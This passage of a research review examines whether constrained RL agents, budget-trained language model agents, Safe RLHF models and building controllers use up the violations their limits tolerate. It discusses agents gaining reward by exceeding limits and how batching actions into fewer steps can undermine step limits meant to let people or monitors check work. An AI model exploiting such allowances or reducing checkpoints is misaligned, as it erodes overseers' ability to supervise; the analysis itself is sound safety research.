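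The broadest recent evaluation is by Tomilin and colleagues, who built a faster benchmark modelled partly on Safety-Gymnasium. They trained seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25, and repeated each training run with ten different random seeds. PPO-Lagrangian finished below the limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, and the PID version in 19. CRPO, which uses no multiplier and instead switches between raising reward and lowering cost, finished below it in 14.

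Agents finished further below the cost limit with some methods than with others. PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowance in two of the tasks, navigating to goals and running with a four-legged robot. SAC-Lagrangian, which also has a multiplier but learns from a store of past experience, finished those tasks at costs of 5.4 and 0.4.

*SGPC* (2026) reports that other methods that learn from stored experience also had costs far below the limit, which was 15, in most of its results. Its own method had costs of 0.1 to 4.1. Three results were well above the limit, but these violations didn't generally bring more reward. On the four-legged robot task, a multiplier method earned 1,525 at an average cost of 44, while SGPC's method earned 2,760 at a cost of 0.1.

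*SteinGate* (2026) found that its multiplier baselines stayed above the cost limit on Safety-Gymnasium, while CPO stayed close to the limit or above it. An older benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), had ranked multiplier methods as the safest and reported that CPO-type methods kept their reward high by sacrificing safety.

Some older evaluations give exact costs, which are useful as history. Ma, Ji and Gao used five seeds in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), as did Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues in *e-COP* (2024). Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker used three seeds in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), which tested agents on Safety-Gymnasium and their own simple navigation task, Circle2D.

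In the table below, a result within 15% of the cost limit counts as at the limit. A narrower band would be misleading because these test averages are as noisy as those from the inspection of the two-route policy.

| Evaluation | Limit | Results | Below | At the limit | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SGPC*, 4 tasks, 4 methods | 15 | 16 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Ma and colleagues, 4 tasks, 5 methods | 25 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
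| Agnihotri and colleagues, 7 tasks, 8 methods | 10 to 75 | 56 | 2 | 52 | 2 |
| Eckel and colleagues, Safety-Gymnasium, 3 tasks, 5 methods | 25 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Eckel and colleagues, Circle2D, 4 levels, 5 methods | 5 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Selection may partly explain why the results of Agnihotri and colleagues cluster so tightly. They used the best-performing discount factor for each method and plotted the results with the highest reward among those that satisfied the limit. If violations increase reward, this favours costs just under the limit. Ma and colleagues counted closeness to the limit as a success, so a method that earned the same reward at a lower cost would score worse.

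The same method can also give very different results on different tasks. All the costs in the next table are for a limit of 25.

| Task | Evaluation | Learned multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | Ma and colleagues | 21.0 | 27.7 |
| Car Circle | Ma and colleagues | 151.6 | 35.1 |
| Point Goal | Ma and colleagues | 33.5 | 26.4 |
| Point Goal | Eckel and colleagues | 27.1 | 42.6 |
| Point Circle | Ma and colleagues | 92.0 | 12.9 |
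| Point Circle | Eckel and colleagues | 74.7 | 13.2 |
| Hopper Velocity | Eckel and colleagues | 15.1 | 18.7 |

In both evaluations, CPO finishes below the limit on Point Circle and multiplier methods finish far above it. On Point Goal, the evaluations differ on which approach has the lower cost. The small number of seeds may partly explain the difference. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for such averages extended about 40% either side of the average with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs happened to give similar values, which made the result look more certain than it was.

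### What happens when the limit moves

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, and reported that it reliably adapted to each limit on all tasks. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. This fits the theory that each extra unit of allowance adds no more reward than the one before.

Agnihotri and colleagues retrained agents on two tasks, with two cost limits for each task, and found that the cost under their own method converged to whichever limit they had set. Their other results allow a similar comparison for P3O, which adds a penalty when the estimated cost is over the limit.

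| Task | Limit | P3O's final cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 10 | 9.9 | 89.1 |
| Point Circle | 20 | 19.1 | 162.4 |
| Ant Reach | 20 | 18.9 | 61.1 |
| Ant Reach | 25 | 24.8 | 73.6 |

On Point Circle, each extra unit of cost came with about 8 more units of reward, as expected if the limit was binding. The evidence from Ant Reach is weaker because the confidence intervals for cost overlap.

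Shperberg and colleagues used cost-limit curricula, which start a training run with a loose limit and then tighten it, so that the agent can explore freely before it has to comply. They trained a simulated car on three crowded Safety Gym tasks, with five seeds, and applied the full limit for the last 5% of training.

Three of the curricula lowered the cost limit from a starting value to a final value on a fixed schedule. Averaged over the schedule, the limit exceeded its final value by 42% of the difference between the two under the exponential schedule, 50% under the linear one and 64% under the cosine one. The extra cost during training was also lowest for the exponential schedule and highest for the cosine. By the end, the PPO-Lagrangian agents complied with the final limit, while CPO agents often didn't, with or without a curriculum.

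A fourth curriculum tightened the cost limit only once the agent's reward and cost had stabilised. PPO-Lagrangian agents trained this way earned 40% to 900% more reward than agents trained under the final limit throughout, at a similar final cost. The agents trained the ordinary way had therefore not found the highest-reward behaviour the limit allowed.

In a small grid world, the agent had to cross at least five river tiles to reach its goal, and the limit was exactly five. Agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned to stay at the start and used none of the allowance, while agents trained with a curriculum learned to cross. In another layout, the limit was one tile and a dry route led around the water. Agents trained directly found the dry route, but those trained on the three fixed schedules kept wading through the river after the limit had tightened. So the final cost can depend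 on earlier limits as well as the current one.

Ma and colleagues let the algorithm adjust the budget. It first maximises reward under a generous budget, then minimises cost while keeping that reward, and uses the resulting cost as the next budget. If the cost settles above the designer's limit, the algorithm moves the policy towards lower cost. If it settles far below, the algorithm enlarges the budget. An agent trained this way may finish near its limit partly because its designers wanted it to use the allowance.

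Using more of a cost allowance doesn't always increase reward much. Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot with a limit of 2 on each of several costs. Adding a gradually tightening budget to a standard method raised the cost of abrupt changes in the robot's actions from 0.94 to 1.52, but its reward only from 0.85 to 0.86. With their own method, the robot's reward was 0.93 at a cost of 1.44. None of these agents reached the limit.

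*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in language model training, where a looser limit on a harm score made responses more helpful but less harmless. Some changes to the limit are too small to test. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), an extra term in the multiplier update tightened the effective limit by only about 0.001. The final cost was 40.2 with the term and 40.7 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

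### What average cost hides

In tests by Eckel and colleagues, CPO's cost averaged 42.6 on Point Goal. The worst half of its episodes averaged 85.2, twice that, so the other half must have had no cost. A multiplier method averaged 27.1, close to the limit of 25, but the worst half of its episodes averaged 49 and the best half about 5.

The multiplier agent was close to the limit without having learned the task. Its average reward was −1.6, while agents with costs around 60 earned about 26. It is therefore very unlikely that its violations earned it extra reward, even though its costs look much like those of the two-route policy, which alternates between costs of 0 and 50.

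Other averages also include episodes with far higher costs. On a Car Goal task in *Saute RL* (2022), a paper on agents that can see their remaining safety budget, three standard constrained methods had average costs of 14 to 17 during training, but in a tenth of their episodes the cost was at least 48 to 53, depending on the method.

An average also doesn't show whether violations are scattered or continuous, which matters because a robot that stays in a danger zone may do more harm than one that repeatedly touches its edge. Eckel and colleagues therefore proposed expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode in a training batch, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch, then average across batches. Their published scores cover only the worst 10% of batches, with separate figures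 for each third of training.

On the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC, a method that limits CVaR, both averaged a cost of 0.11 per step over all of training. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which means that in its worst batches WCSAC spent about half an episode in the forbidden region without a break. On Point Circle, SAC-Lagrangian had almost twice the cost per step of TRPO-Lagrangian, a multiplier method related to PPO-Lagrangian, but its EMCC in the last third was lower, at 0.21 compared with 0.58 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

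A low EMCC can also be misleading. On the two hardest levels of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it took the shortest path through the forbidden region. After training, its cost was 9 in essentially every test episode, against a limit of 5. Its EMCC of about 0.19, in episodes of up to 50 steps, suggests a single crossing of about nine steps. It also had the highest reward of the five methods, so it gained reward by going well over its limit.

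Because EMCC describes behaviour during training, it can't show how a trained agent uses its allowance. Paths recorded by Tomilin and colleagues give some idea. In one episode of their goal task, an unconstrained agent cut through hazards and reached 33 goals, while one trained with CRPO went around most of them and reached 31. In a circling task, the unconstrained agent was outside the permitted area for the whole episode, while the constrained agent stayed inside and briefly touched one hazard.

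### Profit, steering or error?

A learned multiplier explains why an agent's cost can match its limit so closely, but not why the cost rises when the limit does. The multiplier can't go below zero, so it can penalise violations but never reward them. If an agent's cost doubles after the designer doubles the limit, something other than the multiplier must be raising it.

Agents may violate constraints more under a looser limit because violations bring more reward, or because the agents have less reason to learn the skills needed to avoid hazards. Changes in reward help to separate these explanations. When P3O's cost on Point Circle rose from 9.9 to 19.1, its reward rose by about 80%, which suggests that the extra violations helped the agent earn more reward.

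Even when violations can raise reward, an agent may use its allowance badly, so a cost near the limit is a poor measure of how much the agent gained from its violations. Tomilin and colleagues found that the final cost stayed close to the limit across most settings of PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version, while reward varied widely. On their box-pushing task, lowering the setting that controls how far the policy can change in each update raised the reward of both methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

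Errors in estimating future cost can push the final cost above or below the limit. Jiang, Mai and colleagues argue in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* that methods which turn a limit on a whole run into limits on single decisions have to estimate future cost, and that errors make the agent too aggressive or too conservative. The estimate can even miss a danger completely. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* constructs a one-step problem in which the cost estimate doesn't register an unsafe action at all. The multiplier grows without bound, but the agent stays unsafe because the estimate doesn't identify which action to avoid.

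The average cost over seeds can also be near the limit when no single agent's cost is. On one level of Circle2D, SAC-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 6.3 against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues report that the agent ignored the forbidden region in some runs, and in others stopped at a safe spot and had a cost of zero.

Some agents stay within the limit on tasks where violations bring little or no benefit. At the easiest level of two tasks in the *CRAX* benchmark, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, unconstrained PPO finished within the cost limit of 25. The four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked through training never exceeded the limit there. On Humanoid Height, however, unconstrained SAC finished above it. A limit that has no effect on one learning algorithm may therefore constrain another that finds different ways to earn reward.

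## Do language model agents spend and shift the budgets they are given?

Language model agents can learn to adjust their spending to a budget stated in their prompt, and they do more work in each step when steps are scarce. The evidence for this comes from budgets on computing resources, not from safety rules. Safety training often limits a model's average harmfulness, so a model can satisfy the limit even if many of its answers are unsafe.

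### Training agents to keep to a stated budget

A language model agent works through a task over many turns, each time choosing an action and reading the result. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, to do this within a budget (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, 2026). Most of their tests used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which the agent writes Python code to complete everyday digital tasks.

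Each budget limited one resource: turns, API calls (requests from the agent's code to an app) or tokens (the fragments of text the model generates, including its reasoning). Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each resource, on six budget sizes. The agent saw its total budget at the start and its remaining budget after every turn. In most versions, it was able to overspend and so learn from the consequences.

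Before this training, when the models were only told their budget, the larger one solved 37% of tasks within 36 steps and the smaller one solved 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but the agents then spent about the same amount whatever their budget.

Most rewards that penalised overspending improved both the success rate within budget and the share of runs that stayed within it. Agents also generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger. They made far more API calls on harder tasks, but the number of calls barely changed with the budget, perhaps because a task needs a certain number of calls regardless of the limit.

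Agents that spent more generally solved more tasks. This matches what happened when researchers loosened the cost limits of simulated robots, and suggests that the tighter budgets limited performance. At larger budgets, the success rates of the better reward designs often converged, as expected once a budget no longer limits an agent. The agents also adapted to AppWorld budgets they had not seen in training, and to a second benchmark without further training.

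### What the penalties taught

Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways of making the reward depend on the budget, five of which are shown in the table. All five give 1 for success within budget and 0 for failure within budget, but they treat runs that exceed the budget differently. The middle columns show the reward for a run that uses 50% more than its budget.

| Reward design | Success, 50% over | Failure, 50% over | Chance of success that justifies going 50% over | Average gap to the best design |
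|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for overspending (Gate) | 0 | 0 | None | 3.3 points |
| Fixed negative reward (Gate-Neg) | −1 | −1 | None | 6.0 points |
| Penalty that grows along a curve (Sigmoid-Gate) | 0.54 | −0.46 | Above 46% | 3.8 points |
| Penalty that grows in a straight line (Linear-Mag) | 0.75 | −0.25 | Above 25% | 14.0 points |
| Learned price plus a growing penalty (Dual), at the highest price | 0.25 | −0.75 | Above 75% | 2.9 points |

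The fourth column is for an agent that has reached its limit without finishing and can either stop and receive 0 or carry on and perhaps succeed. Under the straight-line penalty, carrying on has a higher expected reward than stopping whenever the chance of success is above 25%. The last column shows how far each design's success rate within budget fell below the best design's, averaged over all the settings tested. The straight-line penalty did worst, which makes sense because it often rewards successes that come too late to count.

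The fixed negative reward generally produced the best compliance but somewhat reduced success. Lamb and colleagues suggest that it may make agents hesitant near the limit. For example, if an agent has a 40% chance of finishing within budget and a 60% chance of overspending, the expected reward for trying is 0.4 when overspending earns 0. When overspending earns −1, the expected reward falls to −0.2, so the agent does better by giving up. The agent can't always avoid this choice by stopping exactly at the limit, because ending the task also takes a step, and an agent with a token budget doesn't know exactly how long its next turn will be.

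Cutting off every training run at the limit worked less well than letting runs continue past it with no reward. The average gap was 7.6 points with the cutoff and 3.3 without it. Runs that continue include examples of overspending, which training can then discourage.

Differences of about a point between designs mean little because most comparisons used a single training run. When Lamb and colleagues repeated training with the straight-line penalty, results differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets.

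Dual and a related design also tolerate some overspending, but aim to limit it to 5% of runs at each budget size. They adjust the penalty for overspending as a learned multiplier does. If overspending helps the agent and the penalty settles below its cap, the overspending rate should settle at 5%. If the penalty reaches its cap, the rate can stay above 5%.

Because each budget size has its own 5% limit, an agent can't make up for often exceeding tight budgets by staying within generous ones. But each limit still covers easy and hard tasks together, so the agent could exceed its budget on most hard tasks and rarely on easy ones.

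### Fitting more calls into each step

Agents trained with three of the designs also did more in each step when they had fewer steps. They made around 1.9 API calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents trained on task success alone made about one call per step at every budget. At that rate, a 10-step budget allows about 10 calls, compared with about 19 at 1.9 calls per step.

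The prompt for step budgets advised the agents to put several independent calls into one block of code and warned that making one call per step wastes budget, so the agents didn't discover batching for themselves. The models already batched some calls before budget training, averaging 1.45 calls per step at a budget of 15, compared with 1.63 to 1.76 after it. These averages include only runs that finished within budget. Runs with more calls per step are more likely to finish within 10 steps, so selection may explain part of the rise at tight budgets.

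Whether an agent can legitimately stay within a limit by doing more in each counted unit depends on why the designer chose that unit. If the designer limits steps because each one requires running the model again, batching actions into fewer steps saves the resource the limit is meant to save. If the limit is meant to let a person or a monitoring program check the agent's work after each step, batching undermines it because more happens between checks. Batching would also undermine a step limit meant to protect the apps from too many requests, because each step could contain more of them. In those two cases, the log would still show an accurate number of steps, but that number would be a worse measure of what the designer wanted to limit.

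Batching also means acting with less information. In BabyAI, a text-based grid world, an agent with a budget of seven turns sent seven moves in one turn and finished the task in four. It saw nothing new until all seven moves were complete. In AppWorld, an agent with two steps left decided to combine several delete calls in one step, although its general instructions told it to write small chunks of code and to make sure everything worked before any irreversible change. An agent that is running out of steps may be unable to follow both this advice and the advice to batch.

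An experimenter could distinguish acceptable batching from evasion by measuring the quantity the limit is meant to control. This might be the total time the model runs for a budget on computing time, or the number of irreversible actions between checks for a limit meant to allow supervision.

These budgets limit resources and are not safety rules. An agent that uses all 36 of its steps has broken no rule, and one that uses a 37th has wasted some computing time but probably harmed nobody. The experiments show that a language model can learn to read a number and plan around it. It would also need this ability to exploit a stated safety allowance, though the experiments don't show that it would do so.

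### When safe answers offset harmful ones

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward for training the language model. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. One model scores helpfulness as a reward and another scores harmfulness as a cost. A response with a cost above zero counts as unsafe, but training maximises expected reward while keeping only the average cost at or below zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* explains that the limit applies to an average because it is hard to train a neural network to keep the cost of every possible response below zero.

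This rule permits what Peng and colleagues call "safety compensation", in which very safe answers offset harmful ones. They compared Safe RLHF with their own method, RePO, which penalises only unsafe responses and rewards safe ones only for helpfulness. In the table, the cost model judged the first set of safe responses, and GPT-4 judged the second on mostly different prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
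|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF easily met the limit on average cost, although 23% of its responses were unsafe. Its safe responses must therefore have had an average cost of −9 or lower. RePO reduced the unsafe share to under 9% and achieved a higher average helpfulness score than Safe RLHF. But RePO is meant to make every response safe, which it didn't achieve, and GPT-4 rated almost a third of the answers unsafe. The cost model's scores may be too favourable because the same model had guided the training.

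This result shows pooling, but it isn't evidence that the model used up its allowance. Its average cost was −6.92, and would have been near zero if it had.

### Does harm rise with the harm budget?

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) varied the budget for a model that answers questions about images, as other researchers did for simulated robots. A separate scoring model estimated the probability that each response gave real help with a harmful request, and the budget capped the average of these estimates. Models trained with budgets of 20%, 10% and 5% gave harmful help on 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% of new adversarial prompts, respectively.

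Harm rose with the budget, but not proportionally. The 20% budget probably had little effect, because models trained without a budget gave harmful help on only 8.9% or 13.1% of the test prompts, depending on the training method. Harm exceeded the strictest budget, although the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

These models also had little to gain from harmful answers, because the reward on harmful prompts was one minus the estimated probability of harmful help. Each harmful answer therefore lowered the reward even without a budget. A looser budget reduced the pressure to improve but didn't reward harmful answers, so the extra harm under looser budgets is poor evidence that the models were exploiting their allowance.

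Han also showed that errors in the scoring model change the real limit. If the scorer overstates the rate of some behaviour by $b$, a budget of $\varepsilon$ pushes the true rate towards $\varepsilon-b$. One scorer overstated refusals of harmless requests by 16 percentage points. With a 10% budget for refusals, the effective target was −6%, which no model can reach. The penalty for refusing therefore kept rising even though the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests, and the growing penalty worked against the training to refuse harmful ones.

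Correcting the scorer reduced harmful help from 7.6% to 4.8% under one training method, with the same budget. An error in the other direction would be more dangerous, because a scorer that understated harm by 5 percentage points would in effect raise a 10% budget to 15%.

### Limits on single answers, confidence and the tail

Other successors to Safe RLHF change what the limit measures, but some still limit only an average, despite names that suggest a stronger guarantee. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty and prove that a large enough penalty keeps the average cost close to the limit. They acknowledge that this enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". Human evaluators preferred their model's responses in about 60% of comparisons.

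They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. It rated as unsafe a response that told a novelist a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. Averaging such scores carries their errors into the result, in addition to the problem of pooling.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test before releasing a model. They first train the model under a pessimistic limit, which adds a margin for uncertainty to the average cost. They then measure its cost on prompts not used in training and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. At a 90% confidence level, the method should have at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit.

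This failure never occurred in 30 trials with a small model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time. In a separate comparison, a single trial with five limits, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest and the new method met all five.

The guarantee covers only the average, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test used. The cost model learned only from comparisons between responses. Adding 10 to all its scores would leave every comparison unchanged, so this training doesn't ensure that a score of zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

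A probability limit addresses pooling more directly. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) try to stop a model from becoming less safe when developers train it on a new task. For each of 5,000 safe example answers, they measure $\Delta_i$, the increase in the model's loss on that answer. A higher loss means the model is less likely to give the answer. At most 5% of the examples may have a $\Delta_i$ above 0.1.

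Training can't easily optimise a yes-or-no count, so they replace it with a smoother function. With the settings in their main experiments, the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(10\,\Delta_i,\,0)\le 0.05$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. This is stricter than the original 5% rule, because it limits severity as well as frequency. An increase of 0.5 on just 1% of examples would use the whole allowance, and improvements elsewhere earn no credit. Entesari and Fazlyab report that the method consistently outperformed earlier defences on three models when half of the new training data was harmful. *Every Sample Counts (2026)* goes further and sets a limit for each training sample.

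Tail-based methods focus on the most harmful responses. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rank a model's responses by harm score and compare each one with the original model's response at the same rank. The improvements, weighted by rank, must add up to at least 10.

With equal weights, this rule has a loophole because it adds up improvements without subtracting declines. If the safer half of the responses improved by 20 and the more harmful half got worse by 20, the total would be 10 and the model would pass. Weights based on conditional value at risk (CVaR) close this loophole by counting only the most harmful responses.

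The measured benefits were modest. With CVaR weights, the cost model classified 97% of responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Equal weights gave 92% and focusing on a single position gave 88%, though both results varied considerably between training runs. The CVaR model was also less helpful than the Safe RLHF model and had a higher average cost, so its tail became safer while its other responses got worse.

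On a separate set of adversarial prompts, a GPT-4o-mini judge rated the CVaR model's response higher in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF's higher in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach that trains the model to raise the average reward of its worst responses, without setting a limit.

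### Has a language model knowingly used a tolerated violation?

None of the experiments discussed here shows a language model knowingly using an allowance for violations. In Safe RLHF and similar methods, the model never reads the limit, which affects it only through the training signal, so a harmful answer that the average permits isn't evidence that the model decided to use the allowance. Lamb and colleagues' agents did read their resource budgets, but they were prompted to stay strictly within them and weren't told that two of the reward designs tolerated overspending in 5% of runs.

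The agents reasoned explicitly about their budgets. Before sending its seven moves, the BabyAI agent noted that its plan was "well within my 7 turn budget". A model that can plan around a turn budget could presumably also plan around a violation budget.

A researcher could test whether an agent knowingly uses a violation budget by telling it what share of its actions may break a safety rule, giving it a task that is easier if it breaks the rule, and then changing the stated share without retraining the agent. If violations rose and fell with the stated share, and the agent's reasoning referred to it, this would be good evidence that the agent was knowingly using the budget. The researcher could also ask the agent about its rule. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints? (2026)* already compares what models do after constraint training with what they report about their constraints.

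## Do feedback controllers use up the violations they are allowed?

Some feedback controllers use almost all the violations they are allowed, mainly because engineers designed them to. The best evidence comes from heating and cooling systems, where a violation means a room is slightly too warm or too cold. There is less evidence from systems where violations cause wear or danger, and it comes mostly from simulations.

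### Planning with a safety margin

A heating controller based on model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the building and a weather forecast to predict the indoor temperature over, for example, the next 24 hours. It finds the heating plan that uses the least energy while keeping the predicted temperature within the comfort range. It then carries out only the first 15 minutes of that plan, measures the temperature and plans again.

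The predictions are never exact, so a plan that holds the temperature right at the minimum will often let it fall below. Engineers therefore add a safety margin. If predictions an hour ahead are sometimes off by 0.5°C, the controller can aim to stay 0.5°C above the minimum. A wider margin prevents more violations but uses more energy.

The building standard EN 15251 tolerates discomfort for 5% of the time, a figure Shi and Jones trace to its Annex G. Over a week, that is 8.4 hours. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013) points out that room temperatures can occasionally leave the comfort range without major harm.

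### A controller that adjusts its own margin

The right margin depends on prediction errors that nobody knows in advance. Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2026), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, therefore let the controller set the margin from its own record of violations. They adapted the method of Shi and Jones to buildings, and kept its running number, $\alpha_t$, which changes at every step:

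$$\alpha_t=\alpha_{t-1}+\eta\,(\alpha-v_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the limit, $v_t$ is 1 if the temperature is outside the comfort range at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. In the simulations a step lasted 15 minutes and $\eta$ was 0.5. With a 5% limit, each safe step raises the number by 0.025 and each violation lowers it by 0.475.

A copy of this number, capped between 0 and 1, sets the margin. The controller compares its predictions with a week of past measurements and ranks the errors by size. When the capped copy is 0.1, the margin covers the smallest 90% of those errors. At 0.5 it covers the smallest half, and at 1 there is no margin. If the number starts at zero, the controller drops its margin completely after 40 safe steps, or ten hours. Three violations in a row then take the number below zero.

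When that happens, the building's ordinary thermostat control takes over as a backup, with cautious settings. In one simulated house, it heats to 22°C, a degree above the minimum for occupied hours. The backup also takes over if the temperature leaves a much wider range, such as 15 to 30°C.

The controller doesn't schedule violations to fill a quota. A smaller margin lets the temperature drift closer to the edge of the comfort range, and prediction errors then push it across. The planner may also accept a small violation to save energy, because its penalty for leaving the range grows with the square of the excess.

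### Why the average settles at the limit

Adding up the updates from step 1 to step $t$ gives $\alpha_t=\alpha_0+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\alpha-v_i)$. Rearranging this gives the average violation so far:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}v_i=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_0-\alpha_t}{\eta\,t}$$

If $\alpha_t$ stays between two fixed numbers, the last term shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so the average converges to the limit. The lower bound alone is enough to keep the long-run average from exceeding the limit, while the upper bound keeps it from settling below.

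The backup controller puts a lower bound on $\alpha_t$. Shi and colleagues assume that once the backup has run for $n$ steps, it keeps the average violation rate at or below the limit. Under this assumption, they prove that $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\eta(1-\alpha)(n+1)$. If $\alpha_t$ starts at zero, the number of violations therefore never exceeds the permitted share by more than $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$. With a 5% limit and a backup that needs two hours, or eight steps, the excess is always less than nine violations.

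The ceiling on $\alpha_t$ exists only if the controller would break the limit when running without a margin. If the weather is too mild for that to happen, $\alpha_t$ keeps rising and the building leaves part of its allowance unused.

The update closely resembles the one for a learned multiplier, with the sign reversed. But a multiplier cannot fall below zero, so once it gets there, further safe episodes don't let an agent commit more violations later. Here only the copy of $\alpha_t$ that sets the margin has a cap, and $\alpha_t$ itself can rise far above 1. Suppose a building with a 5% limit has no violations for 100 mild days, leaving 480 allowed violations unused. If the weather then turns cold and the controller violates the comfort range 20% of the time without a margin, it can continue for about a month before the margin returns. The long-run average would still comply. The experiments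 lasted one to three weeks each, which was too short to test this.

### Results in simulated and real buildings

Shi and colleagues simulated a house in Brussels, a school building in Copenhagen and an office floor in Chicago, each for the two weeks around its peak heating day. The table shows the share of time outside the comfort range, averaged over five runs with different sensor noise.

| Limit | House | School | Office |
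|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 1.10% | 1.07% | 1.19% |
| 5% | 4.46% | 4.24% | 4.82% |
| 10% | 9.12% | 8.26% | 9.40% |
| 20% | 17.43% | 14.96% | 17.75% |
| 25% | 18.51% | 18.08% | 17.78% |
| Planning controller with no margin | 19.93% | 20.79% | 17.99% |

At limits up to 10%, the controller used between 83% and 96% of its allowance. It ended slightly under the limit partly because its running number started at zero, where it is most cautious. In the house, with a 5% limit, it had about 7 fewer violating steps than allowed, out of 1,344 steps in total. At a limit of 25%, the violation rate no longer matched the limit, because even a controller with no margin kept the house comfortable about 80% of the time.

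Violations saved energy, but with diminishing returns as the limit rose. In the office, raising the limit from 1.25% to 2.5% saved 2.6% of the ordinary controller's energy use. Raising it from 10% to 20%, a change eight times as large, saved only another 1.3%. Reinforcement learning agents also gain the most from the first units of their allowance.

Only a small part of the energy saving came from the allowance, and most came from planning ahead and not heating rooms more than necessary. With a 5% limit, the three buildings used 30.1%, 11.2% and 27.1% less energy than under ordinary control. With a 1.25% limit, they still used 29.0%, 8.9% and 23.0% less.

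The researchers then ran the controller in an occupied 200-seat lecture hall in Lausanne and compared days with similar weather across test periods. In a summer week with a 5% limit on violations, the temperature on the matched days was outside the range of 21 to 25°C for 5.00% of the time. The building's default controller had no violations on its comparison days, but the new controller used 20.5% less energy. With a 10% limit, the violation rate on the matched days was 8.33% and the energy saving was 24.3%.

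These comparisons cover only a few days each, and the default controller was easy to beat. Its cooling setpoint was 23°C, two degrees below the top of the comfort range, so it could have saved energy without any violations.

In two other periods, the controller did not keep the violation rate at 5% throughout. In one, the researchers started the running number at 1, which meant no margin, and the rate was above 5% for part of the week before coming down to the limit. In the other, two mild weeks in May, heating and cooling needs were so low that the rate stayed below 5% even after the controller had dropped its margin. Shi and colleagues say that forcing the rate up to 5% would have wasted energy.

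The designers built the controller to track its limit, so the close match between limits and violation rates is weak evidence about what optimisers do by themselves. The May test also showed that the controller used its allowance only when discomfort saved energy.

A controller may use nearly all of its allowance and still gain much less than another with almost the same violation rate. Shi and Jones compared several controllers on a simple simulated system with a 20% limit on violations. They measured each controller's cost relative to one that ignored the constraint. A robust controller, which guards against the worst disturbance, had no violations and a cost of 12.5. An older method that tracks the average had a violation rate of 19.9% and a cost of 5.2, while the new method had a rate of 19.6% and a cost of 1.7. The older method's violations reduced its cost less because it jumped between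 cautious and relaxed behaviour.

### What the count leaves out

The update doesn't depend on how severe the violations are, but Shi and colleagues did measure severity. They used kelvin-hours, the number of degrees outside the comfort range multiplied by the hours spent there. An hour at one degree below the minimum counts as one kelvin-hour.

At the 5% limit, severity was 0.03 kelvin-hours in the house, 0.65 in the office and 0.88 in the school. The school was outside the range slightly less often than the house, but its severity was almost thirty times as high. When the limit for the house went from 5% to 20%, its violation rate roughly quadrupled, while severity rose about sixtyfold, to 1.90 kelvin-hours.

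Pooling over time also hides how often the room is too cold while people are there. People occupy the school for 60 hours a week, but the 5% allowance applies to all 168 hours. Violations are less likely when the building is empty, because the minimum drops from 21 to 18°C. If all the permitted violations fell in occupied hours, the room would be too cold for 14% of those hours.

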